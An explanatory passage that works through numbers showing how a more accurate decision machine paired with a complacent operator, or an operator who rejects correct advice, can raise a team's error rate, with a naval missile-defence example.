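A more accurate machine can make a team perform worse if its operator checks it less carefully. For example, if a machine makes five errors and its operator, who has learned to be careful, catches 80 percent of them, one error gets through. If a better machine makes only two errors but its operator has stopped looking closely and catches 20 percent, an average of 1.6 errors get through.

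That comparison leaves out correct advice that the operator rejects. With only two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, rejecting correct advice produces an error. Suppose both operators reject 10 percent of correct advice.

| Per 100 decisions | Less accurate machine, careful operator | More accurate machine, complacent operator |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 5 | 2 |
| Machine's errors that the operator misses | 1 | 1.6 |
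| Errors from rejecting 10% of correct advice | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Team's errors | 10.5 | 11.4 |

Rejecting correct advice now causes far more errors than accepting wrong advice, because the machine is right much more often than it is wrong. Both teams do worse than their machines would alone.

The careful operator catches four errors, and so improves on the machine only if they reject fewer than four of its 95 correct answers. The complacent one catches an average of 0.4 errors and can reject only one correct answer in about 245 before losing that benefit. Training that makes operators more suspicious can therefore make a team perform worse even if it helps them catch more of the machine's errors. Anyone judging such training needs to count both the errors operators catch and the correct advice they reject.

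A careful operator can look like a liability while the machine is reliable but be very valuable when it fails. Suppose an opponent adopts a new tactic and either machine is now wrong 20 times in 100. If the operators behave as before, the careful one misses four of those errors and adds eight by rejecting correct advice, for a total of 12, compared with the machine's 20. The complacent operator misses 16 and adds the same eight, for a total of 24.

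A navy can keep much of that benefit with less harm if operators who doubt the advice check it rather than reject it. If they then accept the correct answers, the 9.5 extra errors become 9.5 delays. A ten-second delay hardly matters in a headquarters, but against a sea-skimming missile it uses about an eighth of the 82 seconds available.
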